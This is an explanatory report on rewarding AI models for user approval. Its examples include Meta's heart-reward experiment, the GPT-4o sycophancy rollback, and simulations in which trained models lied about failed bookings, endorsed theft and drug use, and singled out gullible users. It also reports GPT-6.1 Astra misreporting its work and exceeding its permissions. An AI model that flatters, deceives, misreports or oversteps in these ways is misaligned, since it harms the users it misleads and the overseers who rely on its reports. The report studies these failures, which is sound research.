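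Simulated tasks can also become harder as the model improves. During RL, Composer began to solve most of its training problems, and problems it always solves teach it little. Cursor therefore trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program while keeping the rest functional, and Composer has to rebuild it. The program's existing tests determine the reward, so nobody has to judge the result, and the supply of such tasks is limited mainly by the number of programs with good tests. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an independent index of coding agents, close to the 67 of Claude Opus 4.7 and the 65 of GPT-5.5 at their highest settings, at about a tenth of Claude's cost per task. Cursor had again changed several things at once, including adding a method that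 inserts a written hint where the model made a mistake, so the result does not isolate the effect of the synthetic tasks.

Users also contribute in ways other than feedback. Cursor chooses its simulated tasks to reflect the most common uses of its product, which it can learn only by watching people use it. Task descriptions in CursorBench have a median length of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks that Cursor examined, and the reference solutions change far more code. A company without users could easily train its model on problems that are too neatly specified. Logs can also serve as ordinary training text. Cassano agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that Cursor's position gave it enough coding data to train at nearly the scale of pretraining. Some of Composer 2's progress before RL may therefore have come from users' work, though not from their reactions.

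As of December 2026, no published experiment isolates the contribution of user data to a frontier model. Such an experiment would train two copies of a model with the same computing power and the same data, except that one would also get users' interactions and the other an equal amount of different code. It would then test both on new tasks. Measuring the value of feedback separately would require a third copy, trained on the interactions without the users' reactions.

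The nearest equivalent comes from Google. In *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering*, Kini, Chandra and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini on about a trillion tokens of Google's internal engineering data and compared it with the standard model in a blind A/B test with 29,000 developers. Developers using the customised model needed 23% fewer iterations per turn, and about 17% more of the generated code survived. Much of the data recorded how developers solved problems. For example, Google's editor saves snapshots as a developer works, so the researchers could find a moment when a program failed to build and a later one when it succeeded, and train the model on the changes in between. This produced millions of examples that nobody had to label.

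These gains are much larger than Cursor's from live training, but the two results are not directly comparable. Google's code relies on private libraries and tools that would not have appeared in Gemini's public training data, so the customised model had a lot to learn about them. The data also consisted mainly of developers' own work, such as code, reviews and repairs. The experiment did not test whether training on their reactions to a model's suggestions as well would have improved the results further.

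## What happens to a chatbot that is rewarded for users' approval?

When a company rewards a chatbot for users' approval, users approve of it more, largely because it sounds warmer. In the two best-documented cases, at Meta and OpenAI, the chatbot also became worse in ways that did not show up in users' ratings.

Coding assistants can be judged later by whether the developer keeps the code, but chatbots lack this check. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to confront their sister about a loan will rate the answer, if at all, soon after reading it. The company usually never learns how the talk went.

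### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama chatbot that differed only in the weight of the heart reward. The reward model that supplied this reward predicted hearts fairly well, scoring an answer that had received a heart above one that had not about 85% of the time. Its scores hardly depended on length, so the chatbot could not increase its reward much just by writing more.

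Meta then assigned users at random to the three versions and counted hearts over at least a million prompts per version. The helpfulness and heart scores in the table come from reward models, and the two safety measures come from separate sets of test prompts.

| Measure | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
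| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is solid, but the 9.7% gain is doubtful. To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, Han and colleagues divided it by the variation that chance alone would typically produce:

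z = (p₁ − p₀) / √(2p(1 − p) / N)

Here p₀ is the share of answers that received a heart without the heart reward, p₁ is the share with it, p is the average of the two, and N is the number of prompts per version (one million). A z above 1.96 is conventionally considered significant. The weight of 0.3 gives a z of about 5.9, and the weight of 0.1 gives about 2.1, just above that threshold.

The formula treats every prompt as an independent trial. But Meta assigned users, not prompts, to versions, and some people presumably give hearts much more readily than others. If each user sent ten prompts, the variance would be 1 + 9ρ times as large, where ρ is the correlation between one user's reactions to different answers. A ρ of 0.02 would be enough to put the smaller result below the threshold. The larger result would stay above it for any ρ up to about 0.88.

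### Warmer answers and early goodbyes

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. The average length of answers stayed within 2% of the original. When a user expressed gratitude, the original version's reply included a wish for a wonderful rest of the day, while a reply with a higher heart score included a wish for a blessed day "filled with joy, love, and positivity". Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which had also attracted most hearts in the training data.

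Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions and said goodbye more often. With the weight at 0.3, the goodbyes became reward hacking. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the chatbot said goodbye after every message. This happened because messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The end of a pleasant conversation prompted both the goodbye and the heart, but the reward model learned only that they went together. RL then trained the chatbot to say goodbye even in unpleasant conversations that weren't ending.

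These goodbyes account for little of the gain in hearts. Even if saying "bye" had doubled a message's chance of a heart, the rise in such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would have added only about 2% to the total number of hearts. The warmer tone probably accounts for much more. That makes the problem harder to monitor, because answers in which warmth has replaced substance are harder to count than goodbyes.

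Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because only the differences between such scores are informative. If the differences held for every prompt, and Meta had not rescaled the scores, the Bradley-Terry formula would imply that annotators preferred the original model's answer to the 0.3 version's about 56% of the time, and to the 0.1 version's about 52% of the time. The loss was therefore moderate at the higher weight and slight at the lower one.

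Some of this loss may have occurred because the added reward diluted the others. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally rose together, while hearts and safety tended to conflict. Safety violations rose by 1.4 and 1.3 percentage points in the two versions, so the separate safety reward limited but did not fully cancel the effect of the heart model's bias against refusals. These differences are small and come without margins of error, so they deserve caution.

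The heart model was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. Some users had evidently left hearts because they thought an answer was correct, but the model learned little from those cases. Han and colleagues concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

The reward model still predicted hearts well after chatbots were trained to earn them. Its correlation of 0.95 with users' reactions came from ten chatbot versions that had not been trained to earn hearts, and such predictions often become unreliable once a model is trained against them. Here the average predicted score rose by 18% and 33%, while hearts actually rose by 9.7% and 28%. The predictions were somewhat high but within the margins of error. Meta's difficulty therefore came from using hearts as the reward, since a chatbot could earn them by leaving conversations early, rather than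 from predicting them inaccurately.

Meta had chosen hearts partly because Han and colleagues found that hearts predicted second-week use slightly better than thumbs-up ratings did. However, the published results of the live trial do not include retention, and Han and colleagues suspected that the goodbyes attracted hearts but reduced longer-term engagement. They considered the 0.1 version a healthy balance. They suggested that future work reward hearts only when an answer also scores highly for helpfulness, so that a goodbye would be rewarded only where it made sense.

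### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophancy problem came from an ordinary product update that reached ChatGPT users worldwide. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the problem.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Over the weekend its staff watched early usage and users' comments, and by Sunday they could see the model was misbehaving. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. This removed much of the effect. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

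The update was the latest of several that OpenAI had made to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, engineers test many small changes separately, then combine them and evaluate the result. This one combined the new reward for thumbs ratings with other changes, including to memory and the freshness of the training data. OpenAI believed that these changes had together weakened its primary reward. It also believed that the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

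Changes that look harmless separately can together make a chatbot flatter users if its behaviour depends on a threshold. In the earlier example of the weak business plan, the flattering answer overtook the candid one once the heart weight passed about 0.23. If the weight started at 0.1, either of two separate increases of 0.1 would have left the candid answer ahead, but both together would have raised the weight to 0.3 and put the flattering answer ahead. OpenAI has not published its weights, so this only illustrates how its account could be right.

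Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model looked good, but none of those used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. The A/B tests also looked good, because the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI also had expert testers, staff who spend time talking to each new model. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the model despite these concerns because of the positive signals from users, and a week later called this the wrong decision.

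The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because one of its usual measures is thumbs ratings, which the update had trained the model to improve. A good result on that measure confirmed that the training had worked, but not that it was a good idea, since both the reward and the test would have missed any harm that users enjoyed or failed to notice. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model by a different standard.

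How much the ratings contributed to the problem remains uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each of the changes may have played a part. Removing only the thumbs reward and comparing the results would settle the question, but OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

### Mood and quality

A heart or a thumbs-up records how someone feels just after reading an answer, and both companies used it to measure how good the answer was. For a joke or a birthday message, the user's reaction and the answer's quality are almost the same thing. They differ when a good answer is unwelcome, or when its quality depends on something the user will learn later or never. OpenAI described the mistake in similar terms in its first statement, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

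This problem affects negative ratings less. OpenAI still considers thumbs data useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence that everything went right.

Neither case proves that training on approval causes sycophancy. Meta's experiment isolated the effect of the heart reward but did not test whether the chatbot agreed with false beliefs. OpenAI observed sycophancy but had changed several things at once. Two papers from late 2026 supply some of the missing evidence, which complicates the usual account.

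Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined whether people prefer answers that agree with the user. They took three datasets in which people had chosen between answers, and had an AI grader score how far each answer agreed with the user. In data from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two answers to their own questions, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of cases and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. The two answers were equally agreeable in the remaining cases. The gap was 10.6 points among crowdworkers playing the part of users, and 1.5 points among annotators recruited from five countries to represent diverse values.

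Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This fairly summarizes the three collections together, but the results from Chatbot Arena, the collection closest to live user feedback, look more worrying. Among its users, the gap was 14.2 points for valid factual claims and 23.4 for invalid claims about morals or personal relationships. It was also about twice as large for high-stakes conversations as for low-stakes ones. A company that trained on such votes would reward agreement most strongly in some of the conversations where people most need an objection. For the same invalid moral claims, the annotators from five countries slightly preferred the less agreeable answer, so the preference for agreement depends heavily on who is judging and what they think their task is.

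Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied when sycophancy appears during training. They tested copies of three small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) saved after each training stage. Three benchmarks measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it echoes the user's opinions, and how far it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. After fine-tuning on example answers, but before any preference training, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

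This finding weakens the claim that sycophancy begins with people's ratings. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a company gives live ratings a large weight, because these models went through standard preference training, not repeated optimisation for hearts or thumbs. The finding also fits OpenAI's account rather well. If the primary reward had been holding sycophancy in check, the model must already have had the tendency before the update.

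Rewards can encourage flattery even when they don't come from users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to favour agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had an AI model write instructions for an AI judge to grade by. Some of the instructions rewarded validating the user's views, although nobody had asked for that. A small Llama model trained under these instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values. For supportiveness alone, the difference was 6 percentage points. A company that replaced user ratings with an AI judge could therefore still end up with a chatbot that flatters users, though to a lesser degree.

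### What OpenAI changed

In its account of 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to stop a release, even if it could not measure them precisely and even if A/B tests looked good. This addresses the April mistake by changing which evidence prevails when users' ratings and testers' impressions conflict. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, sometimes let volunteers try a model first, and publish the known limitations of even small updates.

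The first statement also included a plan to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from a model's answers, because so many other things affect them. A person can also be satisfied for months with a chatbot that confirms a false belief.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), by September 2026 a new model of Astra's class also had to pass alignment evaluations, which test whether it acts as people intend, before OpenAI made it widely available to its own staff. OpenAI introduced this rule while tightening its controls after its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and not as an immediate response to sycophancy.

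Later that month OpenAI stopped a release on such grounds, announcing on 28 September that GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, had not met its standards. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. These faults differ from GPT-4o's flattery, although a false report of finished work may please a user just as much.

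The decision involved a trade-off. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved on what Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called "model laziness", the tendency to try less hard when a task becomes difficult. But a more persistent model is also more likely to continue without asking permission. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI would look for the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour.

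Shelving a model is stronger evidence of a changed process than a promise is. But OpenAI has published no user ratings for GPT-6.1 Astra, so this was not a repeat of April 2025, when users approved of a model that testers had doubts about. The rule also leaves room for judgement. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model was similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI evidently accepted some decline in candour in a model that was better at many other things.

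### How sycophantic are current models?

Developers' own tests suggest that sycophancy has fallen since the GPT-4o update. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists a prevalence score of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for its reasoning version. Anthropic found sycophancy "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, though it qualified this with a remark about "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging. But БНТ Новини's *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим*, a Bulgarian report from November 2026, notes that the newest Gemini model missed the score that Google considers well balanced.

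The same report describes an outside test by researchers in Würzburg. They wrote 192 questions in which someone describes manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour, justifies it and asks whether it is all right. The chatbots objected in nine cases out of ten. Some sided with the user in morally grey areas, such as telling a partner white lies to avoid a quarrel. All the models were at least a year old, and each test was one question and one answer, so the result is weak evidence about long conversations with current products.

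In the broadest recent comparison, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages that invited inappropriate agreement and sent them to 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and Grok-4. Depending on the model, the share of cases in which it failed to challenge a claim it should have challenged ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some of the Claude models close to zero. Chatbots therefore need not be heavily sycophantic. However, the newest models tested are already behind the leading ones of December 2026. The messages were also designed to provoke sycophancy, so the figures do not show how often it happens in ordinary use.

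Tests of sycophancy measure different things, so no single percentage describes how sycophantic a model is. In Yang and colleagues' results, the finished Tülu 3 model scored 46% on abandoning correct answers, 94% on echoing opinions and 74% on protecting the user's self-image. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that models also respond quite differently when a user phrases the same point as a question rather than an assertion. It warns that researchers often rely on automated judges without checking them against human perceptions.

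A model may also take a more deferential tone without changing its factual claims. For TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini, claiming to be an expert*, a journalist pressed the free version of ChatGPT with false claims about climate change. ChatGPT kept to the scientific consensus, but when the journalist threatened to leave, it apologised for having been "too defensive". That conversation would have passed a test of factual accuracy but might have failed one of social sycophancy.

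Personal information about the user makes the problem worse. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models. The average increase was 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the models were responding to the match between the person and the question. This complicates one of OpenAI's 2025 remedies, offering more personalisation. OpenAI mainly meant a choice of personalities, but products that also store information about their users supply the kind of profile that had this effect.

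Before any profile was added, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% of messages from users who seemed open to it.

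## Can this training teach a model to deceive or manipulate its users?

In simulations, this training can teach a model to deceive or manipulate its users. Models trained on simulated users' ratings learned to lie about failed bookings and to encourage drug use, and some learned to encourage harm almost only in the users who rewarded it. Research with real users supports parts of the explanation for this behavior but has found milder effects, mostly flattery and a show of friendship.

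### Why ratings reward influence

A chatbot can get a better rating by helping the user more, or by changing what the user believes, feels or wants. Reinforcement learning strengthens both behaviors because both produce the same thumbs-up. The model doesn't need to plan to deceive anyone. If it reports a failed booking as a success and the user is pleased, training makes false reports like this more likely. Williams and colleagues use the term "feedback gaming" for getting good ratings by influencing or misleading the user who gives them.

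The argument has four premises, and a developer could try to block each of them:

1. The reward depends on the user's reaction, not on the result. A company could instead reward results it can check, such as a confirmed reservation, or ask for the rating later. *RLHS* (2025) proposes a substitute for waiting, in which a model simulates what would follow from an answer and the rater sees this before judging.
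2. Some users give good ratings to bad answers, because they enjoy the answer, cannot see everything the model did or do not foresee the harm. Showing users the failed booking would help with the lie, but not with a user who knows the facts and prefers reassurance.
3. The model sometimes gives such answers during training. RL can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries, so safety training that made harmful answers extremely rare might prevent the problem.
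4. Nothing else in the training outweighs the gain. A separate reward for honesty, a penalty for drifting from the original model or a filter on the training data might do so.

Users sometimes reward bad answers, but a model with ordinary safety training may not try harmful ones often enough for RL to reinforce them.

### Four simulated products

Williams and colleagues tested this in November 2024. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, so none repeated within a run. A second language model played the user and rated the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the conversations in the best-rated sixteenth thumbs-up and those in the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, then trained the model on them with KTO. They repeated the cycle with the updated model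 until the ratings stopped rising.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as drinking, theft or violence | To encourage the urge and leave out its consequences |
| Bookings | Apparent success, since users could not see that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, discourage the booking or carry on as if nothing had gone wrong |
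| Advice on a first harmful act | A user who tried the act and enjoyed it | To play down the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's politics | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory so that nobody would notice.

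Such behaviour appeared within a few training cycles, although KTO's only source of new behaviour is the random variation in the model's answers. Training could produce a model that endorsed theft even if the original model never did, because slightly more indulgent answers earned slightly better ratings, and each cycle started from the slightly more indulgent model produced by the last.

The booking setting is the most convincing of the four because it does not depend on gullible users. Anyone who cannot see the tool's error message might thank the chatbot for a reservation that does not exist. The advice setting is the least realistic because the researchers made harmful acts turn out pleasantly, which raised the ratings in the rest of the conversation. They concede that this was artificial.

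### Singling out 2% of users

In the first therapy runs, every simulated user rewarded the model for supporting their harmful urges. Many real people would not, so Williams and colleagues limited this behavior to a group of "gameable" users and had the rest reward sound advice. The model also saw notes about each user, like those a chatbot's memory might hold. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

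Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating everyone else properly. It was about as harmful to gameable users as when they made up a much larger share. The researchers then showed a model trained with 10% gameable users two versions of a restaurant owner who was three days off methamphetamine and struggling to stay awake at work. The model told him to take a small hit when the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, but warned him against relapsing when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

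Feedback from the majority of users does not protect the minority. Suppose 2% of users give a thumbs-up, worth a reward of 1, only to harmful answers, and the other 98% give one only to honest answers.

| Model's behaviour | Reward from the 98% | Reward from the 2% | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest to everyone | 1 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Harmful to everyone | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Tailored to each group | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

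Ratings would fall sharply if the model harmed every user, but they don't fall when it tailors its answers to each user. Tailoring raises the average rating by only 0.02, which a company could easily mistake for an ordinary improvement in satisfaction.

Tailoring pays only if the model can tell the groups apart. Let g be the share of gameable users, t the share of them that the model treats harmfully, and f the share of other users that it treats harmfully by mistake. The average reward is then

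g · t + (1 − g) · (1 − f)

This exceeds the reward for honesty, 1 − g, when g · t > (1 − g) · f. If g is 2%, t has to be more than 49 times f. A model that identifies 90% of the gameable users must therefore misjudge fewer than 2% of the others to earn more than it would by being honest.

Further experiments, with equal numbers of gameable and other users, tested how clear the cues had to be. The model learned to target gameable users even when the notes differed only in whether the person liked red or blue. Without notes, it learned to do so easily when the user's first message revealed which kind of user they were. When that message was ambiguous, it struggled in one-turn conversations but not in two-turn ones. When the opening situations were identical, so that only the rest of the conversation could distinguish the users, it behaved harmfully with 75% of gameable users and 20% of the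 others. By the formula above, targeting with that accuracy would score 0.78 in an evenly divided population, against 0.50 for honesty. If only 2% of users were gameable, it would score 0.80, against 0.98 for honesty. Targeting a very small group therefore requires clear cues, which stored notes about users can supply.

In a post about the paper, Williams and colleagues suggest that the number of gameable examples matters more than their share. For comparison, a language model can discuss Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. If they are right, a model can more easily learn to target susceptible users as a product gains users, even if only a tiny share of them are susceptible.

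### Why the remedies fell short

The researchers first mixed in public data that favours safe answers. This reduced the harm only slightly, even when the safety data made up 75% of the training examples.

They then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In some runs, they used the rejected conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best and none solved the problem.

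In therapy talk and political questions, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned the harmful behaviour from those that remained. Among the acceptable answers, the more indulgent ones had earned better ratings, and the model extrapolated from that pattern. By the end of training, the filter was rejecting almost every therapy conversation. A developer would therefore have to remove the harmful examples and also ensure that, among the harmless ones, slightly worse answers don't consistently earn better ratings. Williams and colleagues consider the second task much harder.

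With bookings, the filter stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to deceive users by talking them out of booking. GPT-4o-mini's input showed that the tool had failed, and its instructions listed hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the experiment, Carroll describes a user who wanted tickets for an international film festival. The model remarked that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. This is harder to detect than a lie, because a user who has lost interest in the festival won't turn up and discover they have no ticket. Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole because, while the incentive remains, removing one form of manipulation may only produce a subtler one.

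GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and a stronger judge might detect this kind of steering. But a stronger judge alone would not have prevented the failure in therapy talk, because GPT-4o-mini had already detected most of the harm there. The conversations it let through were much less harmful than average, so in therapy talk it would be more useful for checking a finished model's answers before users see them.

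### What the tests and the written reasoning missed

Williams and colleagues also gave the trained models two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The sycophancy tests measure whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests one, and whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user claims to like it. The toxicity test has the model complete unfinished sentences. Most scores hardly changed, and those of the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users did not change at all. Adding safety data improved the scores but left the harmful therapy advice largely in place, so a developer relying on these scores could have wrongly concluded that the safety data had worked.

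The behaviour also appeared in situations outside the training data. A model trained only to give advice on harmful acts also lied about bookings. The tests missed the problem because their quiz questions contained no sign of a susceptible user and no harmful plan to endorse. A reader of the researchers' post suggested including each user's stored notes in the tests. Williams and colleagues replied that this would be affordable and would probably reveal some, but not all, of the harm.

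*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures manipulation much more directly than a quiz does. In its experiments, people in the United States, Britain and India talked to a model about public policy, finance or health. The experiments recorded how often the model used manipulative tactics and whether participants' beliefs and decisions changed. They could still miss a model that manipulates only people with particular traits, unless such people are among the participants and the model can recognise them.

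The therapy model's written reasoning was misleading in a different way. The model was trained without written reasoning, but afterwards the researchers asked it to reason on a hidden scratchpad before answering. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, the prompt said that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully after taking methamphetamine. The model concluded that the doctors were wrong and recommended the drug. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning". The model stated an intention to exploit the user much less often, so a monitor would have caught more by checking whether the argument made sense than by searching for bad intentions. However, the researchers repeatedly pressed the model in their prompt to justify its goals, and written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

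### How far the simulations can be trusted

Williams and colleagues built their settings to make the problem possible. The booking tool always fails, so an honest model can never please the user with a successful booking. They say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible situations, not to measure how common it is. The simulated ratings also don't need to resemble most people's, as long as a small minority of real users would rate answers the same way.

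This is a good reply to doubts about the users, but not to doubts about the rest of the training. In the main runs, users' ratings were the only reward. Meta combined its heart reward with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and a company that did the same would probably get less extreme behaviour. The failure of the added safety data suggests that these other rewards may help less than expected, although adding examples differs from adding a separate reward.

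The researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour increased substantially in all of them. They expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, but when they trained models on conversations of up to ten turns, the training became unstable and did not make the models significantly more harmful. They did not use real users because it would have been expensive and possibly unethical, and they cite a concurrent experiment in which trained models misled paid raters.

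Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested how well simulated users match real ones. They had 530 people talk to four chatbots and rank them, then had GPT-4o play each of those people in the same experiment. The simulated users produced the same overall ranking and favoured sycophantic answers about as much as people did. But they matched a person's favourite chatbot only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing, and 40% when GPT-4o could read that person's conversations. People's own scores and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. Simulated users are therefore fairly good evidence that ratings reward flattery on average, but poor evidence about which individuals will reward it, and targeting depends on those individual differences.

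Another simulation found similar harm in different kinds of work. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. Across two training methods and five measures of harm, including misrepresentation and disinformation, harm rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. In the two exceptions, one of the models, Llama, wrote social media posts with less disinformation after training. Many of the increases were small. After one kind of training, Llama misrepresented the product in 2.6% of its sales pitches, up from 2.3%. Real people preferred those pitches to the original model's 56% of the time, but so few contained misrepresentations that nearly all of that advantage must have come from something other than deception.

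### Evidence from real users

For their experiment, Kirk and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on real ratings, which 1,500 people had given to chatbots' answers in 2023. Two years later, 530 of the same people talked to the trained versions and the original without knowing which was which. They rated the trained versions 4 to 6 points higher on a 100-point scale. An AI grader found the trained versions more sycophantic, by 0.5 points on a 10-point scale, and more inclined to act like a friend, by 0.6. Participants gave higher ratings when either trait was stronger, even after the researchers accounted for the length of the answers.

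The ratings therefore rewarded some of the influence that the argument predicts, though half a point of flattery is far less serious than encouraging theft. The training also used a fixed set of old ratings, so the effect could not build up over repeated cycles as it did in the simulations.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined whether users approve of conversations that may harm them. They used a model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated, identifying those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or script personal decisions, such as what to write to a former partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

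Users' ratings depended on whether they noticed the harm. The share of positive ratings was above average when a user had apparently come to believe something false. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's words or judgements in ways that did not reflect their values, and many of these users expressed regret. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated better answers, so the result does not prove that they preferred the harmful ones. Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs was also rare, occurring in fewer than one in a thousand conversations in a separate sample of 1.5 million.

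A reward model built on broader criteria removed the bias towards potentially harmful answers but did little to reduce them. Sharma and colleagues used a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 difficult prompts. The share of potentially harmful answers changed little.

Developers have seen milder feedback gaming in live products. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, much as users left hearts in Han and colleagues' data, but seldom gave one to a useful clarifying question. A model trained to predict these ratings gave long answers higher scores than questions. After an unsuccessful experiment, the developers stopped using its predictions as a direct reward in RL and kept them as additional scores for ranking candidate answers. As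 with the GPT-4o update, the developers describe flattery rather than targeted deception.

### When the model cannot tell users apart

Hiding information about users stops a model from targeting particular people, but it can make the model more indulgent with everyone, as Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the reactions of simulated users, and varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal dispute and the community votes on whether the poster was at fault.

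The original model sided with the poster in 34% of the cases where the community had blamed the poster. After training, this rate rose by 3 to 4 points for every ten percentage points of training users who sought validation, and did not change when there were no such users. The trained model distinguished blameless posters from those at fault as well as before, but sided with both more readily. Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. The rate at which the model sided with posters at fault rose by 11 points when they asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they didn't.

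When the model could see each user's goal during training, it mostly learned to treat users differently according to that goal, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment. It supported at least 96% of the posters who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with at-fault posters who hadn't asked for it.

The payoff table above would not predict the result with hidden goals, because it assumes that ordinary users penalise undeserved support. In Zhang and colleagues' training, the model seldom challenged anyone, so users who might have welcomed a challenge had little chance to correct this through their ratings. The researchers therefore suggest that training also include users who reward being challenged, but they have not tested this.

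Standard tests also failed to detect this change. Qwen's scores on a common sycophancy test moved by about 4 points at most, while its support for posters who were at fault rose by 6 to 25 points. These results come from small models and simulated users, but they imply that a company's mix of raters is part of its reward design. A chatbot whose most active raters want reassurance could become less candid with everyone, including people who have asked it to be blunt.

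## Can users judge work whose outcome they cannot see?

Users can only guess at an outcome they cannot see, and a model trained on their guesses may learn from its failures as if they were successes. A user's reaction can only reflect what the user knows. If a customer thanks an agent for cancelling a flight but the booking still stands, even a perfect interpretation of the thanks will not reveal the mistake. The model that learned to lie about failed bookings exploited users' inability to see the outcome, but an honest mistake that users cannot see gets the same thanks.

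### How a hidden error earns a better rating

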